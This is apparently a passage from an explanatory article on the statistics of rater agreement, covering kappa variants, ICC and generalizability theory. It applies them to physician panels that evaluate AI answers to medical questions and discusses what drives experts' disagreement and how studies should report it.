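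Randolph's kappa, also called free-marginal kappa, uses the same observed agreement but assumes that a guessing rater would choose every score equally often. With five possible scores, chance agreement is always 20%, so the result here is (0.667 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or 0.58. *The reliability and accuracy of operational system data*, a study of a helicopter ambulance database, used it because raters did not know in advance how many cases belonged in each category. That is also true of most panels that score AI answers. Bologna and colleagues chose it because they considered it better than Fleiss' kappa at capturing agreement among experts.

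In its usual form, Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of scores for every answer. Krippendorff's alpha doesn't, which makes it useful when a rater drops out or when researchers divide the answers among a large panel:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha can also weight each disagreement by its size. With squared differences, it is 0.88 for the three doctors. If Doctor 3 had stopped after answer 6, alpha would be 0.89, based on the 26 remaining scores. The calculation leaves out only answers with a single score, because there is no second score to compare. No statistic can make up for scores that are missing for a reason. For example, if doctors skip the answers they find hardest to judge, agreement on the rest will look too good.

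### When nearly every answer gets a 5

Strong models get mostly high scores, which can make kappa very low. Suppose two doctors score 100 answers and both give a 5 to 90 of them. On five of the others, the first doctor gives a 5 and the second a 4, and on the last five the scores are reversed. The table compares this set with one where the doctors also disagree on ten answers, but both give a 5 to 45 answers and a 4 to another 45.

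| | Mostly 5s | Half 5s, half 4s |
|---|---|---|
| Both doctors give a 5 | 90 | 45 |
| Both doctors give a 4 | 0 | 45 |
| One gives a 5, the other a 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement (Cohen) | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Randolph's kappa, five scores | 0.88 | 0.88 |

In the first set, each doctor scores 95 answers a 5 and five answers a 4. Two doctors who assigned those scores at random would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, slightly more than the 90% observed. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. In the second set, the doctors also disagree on ten answers, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa is 0.80.

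Statisticians call this the kappa paradox or the prevalence problem. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to appear once one of two outcomes makes up more than about 60% of cases. Weighting doesn't help here, because all disagreements are one point apart. The intraclass correlation would also be about −0.05.

The negative kappa reflects a real disagreement. Each doctor rated five answers slightly lower than the rest, but they chose five different ones, so their scores don't help identify the weaker answers. In the second set, they agreed on 45 weaker answers. Randolph's kappa is 0.88 in both sets, so it doesn't reflect this difference. It also depends on how many scores the scale offers, including those nobody used. If the scale had offered only a 4 and a 5, chance agreement would be 50% and Randolph's kappa would fall to 0.80 with exactly the same ratings.

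Gwet's AC1, another alternative, assumes little chance agreement when one score dominates and would be about 0.90 for the first set. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes it as less sensitive to skewed data but warns that the usual labels for kappa values don't apply to it.

The problem occurs in real ratings too. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, had three medical students judge each of 2,800 AI answers to patients' questions about their hospital stays. On whether an answer used the evidence in the medical record, pairs of students agreed 76.5% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.222. On whether it answered the question, they agreed only 58.1% of the time, but kappa was higher, at 0.347. About 83% of the evidence judgments were "yes", so chance agreement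 was about 70%, compared with 36% for the other criterion. With three possible labels, Randolph's kappa would be about 0.65 for evidence and 0.37 for answering the question, so evidence would have the higher score.

If every rater gives every answer a 5, kappa can't be calculated, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This happened with five checklist items in *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, where eight raters worked from extracts of medical records. On another item, they agreed 97% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.027. Readers can see what happened in such cases if researchers publish percent agreement and the full distribution of scores alongside kappa.

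### One clinician or the whole panel

The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats scores as numbers and measures the share of their variation that comes from real differences between answers. The rest consists of rater variance, which arises because some raters are stricter than others, and leftover variance, which covers everything else, such as one doctor's dislike of a particular answer.

ICC for one rater = answer variance ÷ (answer variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

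ICC for the mean of *k* raters = answer variance ÷ (answer variance + (rater variance + leftover variance) ÷ *k*)

Software estimates the three variances from mean squares. For the three doctors and ten answers, the mean squares are 4.23 for answers, 0.23 for doctors and 0.16 for what is left over. The answer variance is (4.23 − 0.16) ÷ 3 = 1.36, where 3 is the number of doctors. The rater variance is (0.23 − 0.16) ÷ 10 = 0.007, where 10 is the number of answers. The leftover variance is 0.16. The ICC for one doctor is therefore 1.36 ÷ (1.36 + 0.007 + 0.16) = 0.89. Averaging the three doctors' ratings divides the rater and leftover variances by 3, which raises the ICC to 0.96.

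Papers usually write these as ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,3). The first number, 2, means that the raters are treated as a sample from a larger group. The second is the number of raters whose scores are averaged. The version shown here measures absolute agreement, so unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one doctor is stricter than another.

The difference in ICC between one rater and a panel is small in the invented example because the doctors agree well. It is much larger in *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (Kremer, Knitza and colleagues, 2026), where five rheumatologists rated answers to 80 questions from patients' organisations about lupus and three related diseases. The answers came from ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Google's AI search overview. The ICC was 0.109 for one rheumatologist and 0.379 for the mean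 of five.

The Spearman-Brown formula connects the two figures. If *r* is the ICC for one rater, then:

ICC for the mean of *k* raters = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With five raters and *r* = 0.109, this is 0.545 ÷ 1.436, or 0.38. The 0.38 follows from the 0.109 and the number of raters, so it is not separate evidence of agreement.

Turning the formula around shows how many raters a panel would need to reach a target ICC of *R*:

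*k* = *R* × (1 − *r*) ÷ (*r* × (1 − *R*))

Reaching a target of 0.75, which many researchers call good, would take 0.75 × 0.891 ÷ (0.109 × 0.25) = 24.5, or about 25 rheumatologists, more than most studies could recruit. The confidence interval for the ICC of one rheumatologist runs from 0.091 to 0.129, so the number needed could be between 21 and 30.

The formula assumes that the extra raters are like the existing ones and that their errors are independent. In *Better Together*, a study of quality ratings for intelligence reports, the average ICC was 0.498 for panels of two raters. From this, the formula predicts 0.60 for three raters and 0.88 for fifteen, close to the measured values of 0.608 and 0.897. This is an easy test, because the smaller panels came from the same pool of raters as the largest.

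Ratings with a low ICC for single answers can still be useful for comparing models. The rheumatologists in Kremer and colleagues' study ranked Gemini's answer best 63% of the time and Google's worst 57% of the time, and the patients' rankings showed the same pattern. Random errors largely cancel out over many answers, as with GPT-4's scores for CMB-Clin, but the ratings are of little use for identifying which of Gemini's answers were weak.

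### Why some panels agree so much better

Other studies report far higher agreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, had two specialists in skin and sexually transmitted diseases rate 180 answers on six criteria. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, as did quadratic-weighted kappa. The two specialists gave identical scores 86% to 97% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, had three specialists in oral and facial surgery rate 900 answers about oral cancer. The ICC for their mean rating was 0.959 for accuracy and 0.968 for comprehensiveness.

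Two other studies had results closer to the rheumatologists'. Kara and Işık (2026), in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, had three neurosurgeons rate 90 answers for patients recovering from back surgery. Ispir, Aslan and Akay (2026), in *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses*, had three dentists rate 132 answers to dental questions. The table shows their results for accuracy and Kremer and colleagues' overall figures. Values marked "about" are calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula.

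| Subject of the answers | Raters | ICC, one rater | ICC, panel mean | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connective tissue diseases | 5 | 0.11 | 0.38 | No training |
| Dental care | 3 | about 0.24 | 0.49 | Defined score levels |
| Back surgery | 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Defined score levels |
| Sexually transmitted infections | 2 | 0.79 | about 0.88 | Defined levels, reference points for each question, trial on 3 answers |
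| Oral cancer | 3 | about 0.89 | 0.96 | Reference answers, joint scoring of 10 answers with discussion |

Averaging explains part of the gap when one study reports agreement for a single rater and another for the mean of a panel. The 0.96 for three surgeons is equivalent to about 0.89 for one surgeon, which is still far above the 0.11 for one rheumatologist. The correction matters more at lower values. In the study of sunken chest by Shi and colleagues, the ICC for relevance was 0.69 for the mean of six surgeons, but it would be only about 0.27 for one.

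The ICC also depends on how much the answers vary in quality, because it is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between answers. Suppose the rater variance and leftover variance add up to 0.25, so a doctor's score is typically off by half a point. If the answers' real quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, the ICC is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.80. If the standard deviation is only 0.25 points, the ICC is 0.0625 ÷ 0.3125, or 0.20, even though the doctors are just as precise.

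A wide spread of scores probably raised the oral cancer panel's measured agreement. The models' average accuracy scores ran from 2.54 to 3.80, and the scores for each model's answers varied by more than a point around that model's average. In the back surgery study, 77% of accuracy scores were the maximum of 4. But spread can't explain the result for sexually transmitted infections, where the typical accuracy score was also at or near the maximum. Those two raters gave the same accuracy score 95% of the time, and an ICC of 0.79 means that they mostly marked down the same answers. In the invented set with mostly 5s, the two doctors never marked down the same answer.

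Shared training and a shared reference are other possible explanations. Both high-agreement panels could check answers against a reference drawn from clinical guidelines. Kara and Işık defined every score but deliberately gave their neurosurgeons no reference, because no single guideline covers recovery from this operation. Their results suggest that defining the scores is not enough when each surgeon relies on her own practice. Knowing the questions in advance isn't enough either, since two of the three dentists had helped choose theirs. This evidence is only suggestive, because the five studies also differ in subject, scale and models.

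Discussing an answer before scoring it can raise agreement, but the scores are then no longer independent, and a high ICC may only show that one doctor persuaded the others. Vollmer and colleagues' reviewers discussed only pilot answers, which is good practice. Zhang and colleagues' raters did not compare scores during the study.

Agreement can also come from a shared bias. In a second round, Vollmer and colleagues removed citations from the answers so that raters wouldn't know which models had access to the guideline, but the raters still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. One guideline-based system's average score rose from 3.80 in the first round to 4.78, which Vollmer and colleagues consider consistent with the raters expecting better answers from it. The ICC in the second round was 0.965, even though all three surgeons may have been too generous to the same system.

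### Kappas that can't exist

In *Artificial intelligence as a surgical advisor before a DIEP breast reconstruction* (Tabrisi, Zdolsek and colleagues, 2026), eight plastic surgeons rated three chatbots' answers to 40 questions that patients ask before breast reconstruction. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.963 for accuracy, but −73.428 for choosing the answer that was most correct and easiest to understand, −22.342 for choosing the answer to include in a patient brochure, and −6.125 for problematic content.

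The last three values are impossible. Kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. With two raters, observed disagreement can be at most twice the chance level, so the lowest possible kappa is −1. A value of −73.4 would require more than 74 times as much disagreement as expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa has a higher lower limit for large panels, because many raters can't all disagree with one another on every answer. With eight raters, it can't fall below −1 ÷ 7, or about −0.14.

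Cohen's kappa is also the wrong statistic here because it compares only two raters. Researchers can average it over all pairs in a panel, but that average must also lie between −1 and 1, so it can't be −73.4. The software may have produced a different statistic, such as the ICC for a panel's mean, which has no lower limit and can fall far below −1 when the answers' average scores barely differ.

Tabrisi and colleagues interpret the negative values as a sign that surgeons differ on subjective qualities, and the 0.963 as a sign that they judge accuracy consistently. The surgeons may well agree about accuracy, but if the same procedure produced the impossible values, the 0.963 is no more trustworthy than they are. The paper's abstract includes the 0.963.

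### What a study should report

Labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" cannot replace the coefficients themselves, because studies define them differently. Kremer and colleagues call their panel's ICC of 0.379 moderate, while the other four studies in the comparison count anything below 0.50 as poor. An ICC of 0.65 would be moderate on their scale but good on the one in *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* notes that the most popular labels for kappa use cut-offs that their own creators described as arbitrary.

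A useful report of agreement includes:

- the exact statistic for each criterion, including the weighting of a kappa and the form of an ICC;
- percent agreement and a table of how often raters used each score, so that readers can recognise a prevalence problem;
- the ICC for one rater as well as for the panel's mean, if the study averages scores;
- a confidence interval;
- how many raters scored each answer, and how many scores are missing;
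- what training and reference material the raters had, and whether they discussed any answers before scoring them.

The study by Ispir and colleagues shows why both kinds of ICC are worth reporting. It compared chatbots using the mean of three dentists' ratings, so the reliability of that mean matters for its results. The ICC for a single dentist indicates how reliable the ratings would be if someone repeated the work with one rater.

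The confidence interval matters because the agreement statistic is an estimate. In the back surgery study, the ICC for one neurosurgeon's accuracy scores was 0.25, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.39. To reach an ICC of 0.75, a panel would need 9 neurosurgeons if the true value is 0.25, 22 if it is 0.12, and 5 if it is 0.39. When a statistic has no simple formula for its interval, researchers can use bootstrapping. They draw a random sample of the study's answers, with repeats allowed, recalculate the statistic, and repeat the process thousands of times. *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* used this method for Fleiss' kappa. It also reported Cohen's kappa for every pair of raters and recalculated the ICC without the raters whose scores stood out, which shows whether one person caused most of the disagreement.

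The most useful thing researchers can publish is the table of individual scores, with a code in place of each rater's name. Anyone could then calculate whichever statistic they prefer, find the answers that only one doctor considered dangerous, and check a result like −73.4 within minutes.

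## Why medical experts disagree

Suppose two doctors score Answer D from the short bowel case for completeness. The answer never mentions feeding through the gut. The first doctor gives it a 4 and the second gives it a 2. An agreement statistic would reflect this difference but not its cause, and the right remedy depends on the cause.

| Cause | Why the second doctor chose a 2 | What would help |
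|---|---|---|
| Strictness | She gives nearly every answer a lower score than her colleagues do | Adjusting for her average |
| Reaction to this answer | She is no stricter overall, but has seen patients harmed by long intravenous feeding | More raters |
| Inconsistency | She was tired, and would have chosen a 3 yesterday | More raters, or a second look |
| Vague criterion | She thinks "complete" means a full plan, while the first doctor thinks it means enough for today | Clearer anchors |
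| Missing facts | The question doesn't say when the operation took place, and she assumes it was months ago | A fuller question |
| Unsettled medicine | She belongs to a group of specialists who start feeding through the gut very early | Nothing, if the evidence supports both views |

These causes are easy to confuse. A doctor who expects a full plan will look strict, but only when rating completeness. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), three experts rated AI answers about mental health from 1 to 5. The most lenient expert's average was 0.55 points above the strictest one's. On boundaries and ethical disclaimers, the gap was 1.69 points, and the strictest expert gave a 2 to 332 of 360 answers. That expert probably had a different idea of what an adequate disclaimer is, since careless scoring would not be so consistent, and rating more answers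 would not have closed the gap. *Item response theory model highlighting rating scale of a rubric* describes a similar pattern in a clinical examination, where one examiner was unusually lenient on only four items, all about communication.

### Generalizability theory

A single kappa or intraclass correlation can't separate these causes. *Clinical assessment of transthoracic echocardiography skills* points out that such coefficients account for one source of error at a time, although the rater, the case and the occasion all affect a score. Generalizability theory estimates the effects of several sources together. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, explain that each potential source of error is called a facet. For AI answers, the facets might be raters, questions and days. Each facet's variance component is the amount of variation that comes from it, and a large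 component for raters means scores depend heavily on who gave them.

A study's design determines which components of the variation in scores researchers can estimate. If every doctor scores every answer once, they can estimate the three used in the intraclass correlation: differences between answers, differences in doctors' strictness, and a remainder that combines doctors' reactions to particular answers with their day-to-day inconsistency. To separate the two parts of the remainder, doctors would have to score some answers again after forgetting their first scores. If each doctor scores a different set of answers, strictness is also hard to estimate, because a low average could mean a strict doctor or poor answers.

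Homer (2022), in *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, applied this approach to a British examination for doctors who trained abroad. Each candidate goes through 18 stations with one examiner at each, and the data include 313,593 station scores from 862 examiners. On the scoring scale of 0 to 12, the variance components were 0.685 for candidates, 0.347 for stations, 0.958 for examiners, 0.030 for sittings of the exam and 4.013 for the remainder. At a single station, the examiner's strictness accounted for more of the variation in scores (15.9%) than the candidate's ability did (11.4%).

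Over 18 stations, much of the error averages out. For ranking candidates, only errors that can change their order count:

0.685 ÷ (0.685 + 4.013 ÷ 18) = 0.75

For the actual scores, strictness and difficulty count too:

0.685 ÷ (0.685 + 0.030 + (0.347 + 0.958 + 4.013) ÷ 18) = 0.68

All of a candidate's stations belong to the same sitting, so the 0.030 isn't divided by 18. Both results run from 0 to 1, like an intraclass correlation. The same distinction applies to AI models. If three doctors score every model's answers, a strict doctor lowers all the models' averages about equally and hardly affects their order, though she does affect a claim that 90% of a model's answers score 4 or more.

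### Strict and lenient examiners

Medical educators call strict examiners hawks and lenient ones doves. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, studied 1,259 examiners in a British examination for hospital physicians. Two examiners watched each candidate at the same time and marked independently, so any difference between their marks came from the examiners. Examiners also changed partners, so the researchers could compare people who had never worked together.

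Examiners' strictness explained 12% of the systematic variation in marks, candidates' ability 87% and the difficulty of the stations 1%. Adjusting the marks for strictness would have changed the result for about 4% of candidates. Examiners' strictness was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.46 between earlier and later sittings, or 0.60 among examiners who had seen at least 200 candidates. Most examiners were neither especially strict nor especially lenient, and there was no sharp division between strict and lenient examiners.

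The 12% is not directly comparable with Homer's 15.9%, because McManus and colleagues left the remainder out of the total. Leaving it out of Homer's figures too would raise the examiners' share to 47%. Results also vary widely between examinations. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a test of communication skills in which strictness accounted for 44% of the variation and students' ability for 10.3%. *Variance due to the examination conditions and factors associated with success* reports that examiners at a Paris medical school accounted for little of the variation, and that their differences had more to do with individual behaviour than with position or specialty.

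Two doctors can also have the same average but use the scale differently, one giving mostly 3s and the other many 1s and 5s. Homer (2023), in *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs*, tested for this by comparing examiners' detailed scores with their own overall grades. After accounting for the grade, 33.5% of the remaining variation came from strictness and 6.8% from how far examiners spread their scores. Correcting for both changed 10.5% of pass-fail decisions at single stations, but over the whole exam the error rates were 0.4% for wrong passes and 3.3% for wrong fails, because each candidate had met many examiners. These differences average out much less on a panel of two or three doctors.

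McManus and colleagues advise against asking hawks (strict examiners) and doves (lenient ones) to correct themselves, because researchers can adjust for a steady bias but not easily for one that keeps changing. They suggest pairing a hawk with a dove instead.

*Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)* describes comparing groups of examiners at different sites by having them all score the same videos. Students of equal ability would have received 75.1% from the strictest group and 82.0% from the most lenient. The groups' raw averages were closer together and put the groups in a different order, because the groups had also seen different students. This kind of comparison would be even easier for AI answers, because researchers can send the same text to every doctor.

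### Disagreement in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, broke down the variation in physicians' judgments of AI answers. They used 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a checklist criterion. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and 94% of the cases had judgments from exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases.

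Their model explains each judgment by who made it and which of 34 criteria it concerned. Everything else goes into the remainder.

| Source | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The 2.4% measures how much physicians differed in strictness. The effect is small but not negligible. The variance of 0.0043 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.066, so a typical physician said "yes" 6 or 7 percentage points more or less often than the average of 76%. Still, removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians changed the overall disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

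The 15.8% mostly reflects that some criteria are easier to meet than others, not that physicians disagree. When Borgohain and Mariathas modelled whether the physicians disagreed, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation. Criteria that called for a value judgment caused more disagreement than factual ones, but wording features explained only about 1% of the variation. This is weak evidence that vague wording is harmless, because a study with just 34 criteria could easily miss an effect, and its yes-or-no items leave less room for interpretation than CMB-Clin's "mostly complete".

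Physicians disagreed most about middling answers. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of judgments that were positive. Physicians disagreed in 1.9% of cases where this share was above 94%, and in 38.5% where it was below half. Part of this pattern is automatic, because physicians can rarely disagree when nearly all their judgments are positive. But a weaker version of the pattern remained when Borgohain and Mariathas excluded each case's own judgments from the quality measure.

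A separate group of physicians had also labelled the questions by type of uncertainty. When a question lacked context or was ambiguous, physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain, so the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. When the only uncertainty was in medicine itself, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases, an odds ratio of 1.01. The margin of error runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

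Missing context plausibly increases disagreement because each physician has to imagine who is asking, as when a patient asks about a drug without mentioning a pregnancy. The criteria may also be partly responsible. When a question is incomplete, physicians have to judge whether the answer should have asked for more information, and criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement of any group, at 30.0%. Adding the missing facts would not remove most disagreement, since all the labels for uncertainty together explained only 3.4% of it.

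The result for unsettled medicine is more surprising. It may be because the physicians were judging an answer instead of choosing a treatment. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can agree that an answer explains both options fairly. When physicians give their own answers, they may well disagree. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, physicians answering medical ethics questions agreed with one another only 55.9% of the time.

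### What the 81.8% contains

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remainder as disagreement, made up of physicians' reactions to particular cases and each physician's own inconsistency. But their model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder also includes real differences between answers. Suppose two physicians check whether Answers A and E recommend intravenous nutrition, and both say "yes" for A and "no" for E. They agree completely, but neither the physician nor the criterion accounts for the difference between the answers, so the model counts that difference in the remainder.

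The 22.5% disagreement rate allows a rough estimate of how much of the remainder is disagreement. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the squared difference between two physicians' judgments is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree. The variance within a case is half the average squared difference:

0.225 ÷ 2 = 0.1125

Disagreement between physicians makes up 62% of the total variance of 0.1807. Differences in strictness account for 2.4 of those 62 points, so other disagreement accounts for about 60 of the 81.8 points. The remaining 22 or so are differences between cases on which the physicians agreed. The estimate treats every case as if two physicians had rated it. A few cases had more, but correcting for them would lower the 62% only slightly.

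Disagreement is therefore still the largest part of the variation, but its share is less than 81.8%. The rest, about 38% in HealthBench, is comparable to an intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation that comes from what was rated. It is close to the intraclass correlation of 0.43 among clinicians in *MedHELM*. Borgohain and Mariathas instead contrast that 0.43 with their 2.4%, and suggest that yes-or-no judgments may hide structure that a finer scale would show, but the 2.4% is the share that comes from physicians' strictness.

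No physician judged the same case twice, so the share of the 60 points that comes from individual physicians' inconsistency is unknown, but it could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. When their first diagnosis was atypia, a borderline abnormality, they repeated it only 53% of the time.

The small effect of strictness may also not carry over to five-point scales. On a yes-or-no item, a strict and a lenient physician disagree only about answers that fall between their two standards, whereas on a five-point scale the strict one can take a point off almost every answer. In Homer's data from 2022, where the same performances were scored on two scales, strictness accounted for 15.9% of the variation in the scores from 0 to 12, but only 7.9% in the overall grades from 0 to 3. The number of levels may not fully explain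 this difference, because the longer scale adds up three separate scores. Still, these results and the mental health ratings together make 2.4% a poor guide to a panel that scores from 1 to 5.

### How agreement varies by task

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) combines scores from seven studies in a collection called GRAND-ROUNDS. The collection contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to responses from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The physicians' scores were close enough to count as agreement between 67% and 95% of the time.

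| Task | Largest difference that counts as agreement | Agreement | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions | 10% of the maximum | 95% | 0.90 |
| Diagnosis in published cases | 1 point on a scale from 0 to 5 | 92% | 0.68 |
| Diagnosis in emergency patients | 1 point on a scale from 0 to 5 | 88% | 0.66 |
| Consultation notes | 10% of the maximum | 77% | 0.83 |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 10% of the maximum | 67% | 0.92 |

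Diagnostic reasoning had the lowest agreement but the highest kappa. Physicians who differed by two points on its 19-point scale counted as disagreeing, while the rule for the scale from 0 to 5 allowed a difference of one point, or a fifth of the maximum. Weighted kappa has no such cut-off and can still be high if the responses vary widely in quality. For treatment decisions, Buckley and colleagues added up the scores for several questions before checking agreement, which lets some differences cancel out. The range in agreement from 67% to 95% therefore reflects the rules for counting agreement as well as the tasks.

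They warn that results from very small panels may be hard to reproduce with other raters. The evidence is mostly indirect, because they didn't ask a second panel of physicians to score the same responses. When they had three leading AI models score the same responses using the same written instructions for diagnostic reasoning, the models' average scores were 74%, 59% and 57%. Judges can evidently interpret written instructions quite differently, at least when the judges are AI models. The low agreement among the rheumatologists in the study by Kremer and colleagues is a more direct reason for concern, since the average of two of them would have an intraclass correlation of only about 0.20.

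Buckley and colleagues also trained an LLM judge called PrecepTron to imitate the physicians' scoring, using between 2 and 46 scored cases per task. On three of the five tasks, it agreed with the physicians at least as well as they agreed with one another. It also reproduced the main findings of five published studies. But it learns a panel's biases too. If the original physicians were too lenient, PrecepTron will be as well, so reproducing their results doesn't show that other physicians would agree with them.

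Physicians can disagree even about very short answers. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* introduces MedQADE, a benchmark of 3,800 German exam questions, each with five AI answers of a word or a short phrase. Ten physicians marked answers as correct or incorrect and could see a reference answer. They had not discussed or practised the task together. On the 200 questions that all ten rated, pairs of physicians agreed 84% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.61.

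The physicians agreed much less about whether a question was easy, medium or hard, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21. They had no reference for difficulty, and a neurology question may seem easy to a neurologist and hard to a pediatrician. They could also decline to judge an answer if they lacked the expertise. The typical physician declined for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Without that option, physicians would have guessed on some of these answers, and their guesses would have looked like disagreement about medicine.

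### Consensus or a record of the disagreement

Researchers usually combine several doctors' judgments into one. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, two experts scored 360 AI answers from 0 to 24 and differed on 125. The researchers averaged most of these scores, but for the 18 answers with the largest gaps, from 3 to 8 points, they used a third expert's score instead. This limits the extra work to the answers where it matters most. But if the first two experts noticed different risks, the final score may reflect neither.

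A consensus can also make the judgments look more certain than they were. In MedQADE, only 2.0% of answers ended without a majority. But for most questions, only two physicians rated the answers at first, and 15% of those answers had no majority. The tenth physician then settled nearly all of them, so one person decided about one in seven of the labels for these questions. A stricter tenth physician could have changed many of those labels. MedQADE acknowledges that its consensus may miss some clinically acceptable interpretations.

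Borgohain and Mariathas favour keeping all the physicians' judgments. If a benchmark records only the majority view, a model that matches a reasonable minority view gets the same mark as one that is plainly wrong. Keeping all the judgments lets researchers report results separately for cases where physicians agreed and cases where they disagreed. An LLM judge's disagreement with the physicians also has to be interpreted differently if the physicians disagreed with one another.

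The case for consensus is that some disagreements are mistakes. A doctor who overlooks a dangerous dose would change her score if a colleague pointed it out, and keeping her original vote as a legitimate view would make a dangerous answer look debatable. A full record of votes is also of little use when there are only two raters. In most HealthBench cases, a disagreement is one vote against one, so readers can't tell whether nine in ten physicians would take one side or opinion is evenly divided.

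Researchers can combine approaches by collecting and publishing independent scores first, then asking doctors who differ widely to explain their reasons. If only one of three doctors notices the danger in Answer C, the other two can correct their scores once she points it out. With Answer D, the doctors may know when the operation took place, agree on what "complete" means and still choose a 4 and a 2. Averaging those scores would produce a 3, which neither doctor would give.

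## Choosing the raters and the form of the task

Researchers can't remove all disagreement between doctors, but they choose which doctors to ask and what task to give them. Both choices can change a study's result. In 2026, two blinded studies compared OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, with general-purpose models. OpenEvidence ranked below those models in one study and above them in the other.

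### Whole answers or single sentences

Bologna and colleagues designed CQA-Eval to test whether doctors agree more when they rate an answer as a whole or one sentence at a time. They took 100 questions from patients of K Health, an online clinic. Each question had three answers, one each from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians, hired through a freelance website for $25 an hour, rated the 300 answers, and three of them rated each answer.

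The physicians rated answers both as a whole and sentence by sentence, in alternating blocks. For a whole answer, they stated how far they agreed that it was correct, that it was relevant and that it communicated risks. For sentence ratings, the screen highlighted up to six sentences per answer, one at a time, and the physicians rated each on the same criteria. The table shows agreement between the physicians as Randolph's kappa, with two figures for the sentence ratings. One measures agreement on each sentence. The other measures agreement on the answer after its sentence ratings are combined, so that an answer counts as incorrect if any sentence is incorrect and as relevant if any sentence is relevant.

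| Criterion | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

A doctor can often check whether a sentence is correct without reading the rest of the answer. Answer C from the short bowel case includes the sentence "Luminal nutrients stimulate adaptation of the remnant bowel", which is true wherever it appears, but its relevance depends on its role in the answer. One doctor may see it as the reason for the feeding advice, and another as unnecessary background. Risks are even harder to rate, because the doctor has to notice a missing warning, which no highlighted sentence contains. One of the physicians called the highlighted text "kind of tricky" because it had to be read in context.

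The gain for correctness may be smaller than it looks. When physicians rated each sentence, the three sources' correctness scores averaged 0.93, 0.98 and 0.99 out of 1. If these scores are shares of favourable ratings, the physicians approved about 97% of the time. Two physicians approving at random at that rate would agree 94% of the time, which is also the agreement that a kappa of 0.88 on a two-way verdict implies. The physicians may therefore have agreed mainly because they rarely objected to anything, which is the prevalence problem again.

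Rating up to six sentences of an answer took 460 seconds on average, compared with 239 for rating the whole answer. For 150 answers, that is about 19 hours of a physician's time instead of 10. Bologna and colleagues found that rating three sentences would work nearly as well as rating six and take about as long as rating the whole answer. Scores based on three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores based on all six. But the three are part of the six, so the correlation would be about 0.71 (the square root of 3/6) even if the sentences' ratings were unrelated.

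Rating only a sample of an answer's sentences is also risky when a single sentence can cause harm. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is dangerous, a random sample of three will miss it 62.5% of the time, and a random sample of six 25% of the time. Sampling may be good enough for comparing models' average correctness, but a safety check should cover every sentence.

### What merging the levels does

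The physicians used five levels, from "disagree" to "agree". Before calculating agreement, Bologna and colleagues merged "partially agree" with "agree", and "partially disagree" with "disagree". They say the finer distinctions added variability but no value.

Merging levels of the scale can raise kappa a lot, even with the same ratings. Suppose two doctors approve of all 100 answers, but on half of them one chooses "agree" and the other "partially agree". On five levels they match half the time, and Randolph's kappa is 0.38. After those two levels are merged, they match every time, and kappa is 1. The 0.74 for whole answers is therefore not comparable with a kappa from a study that kept five levels.

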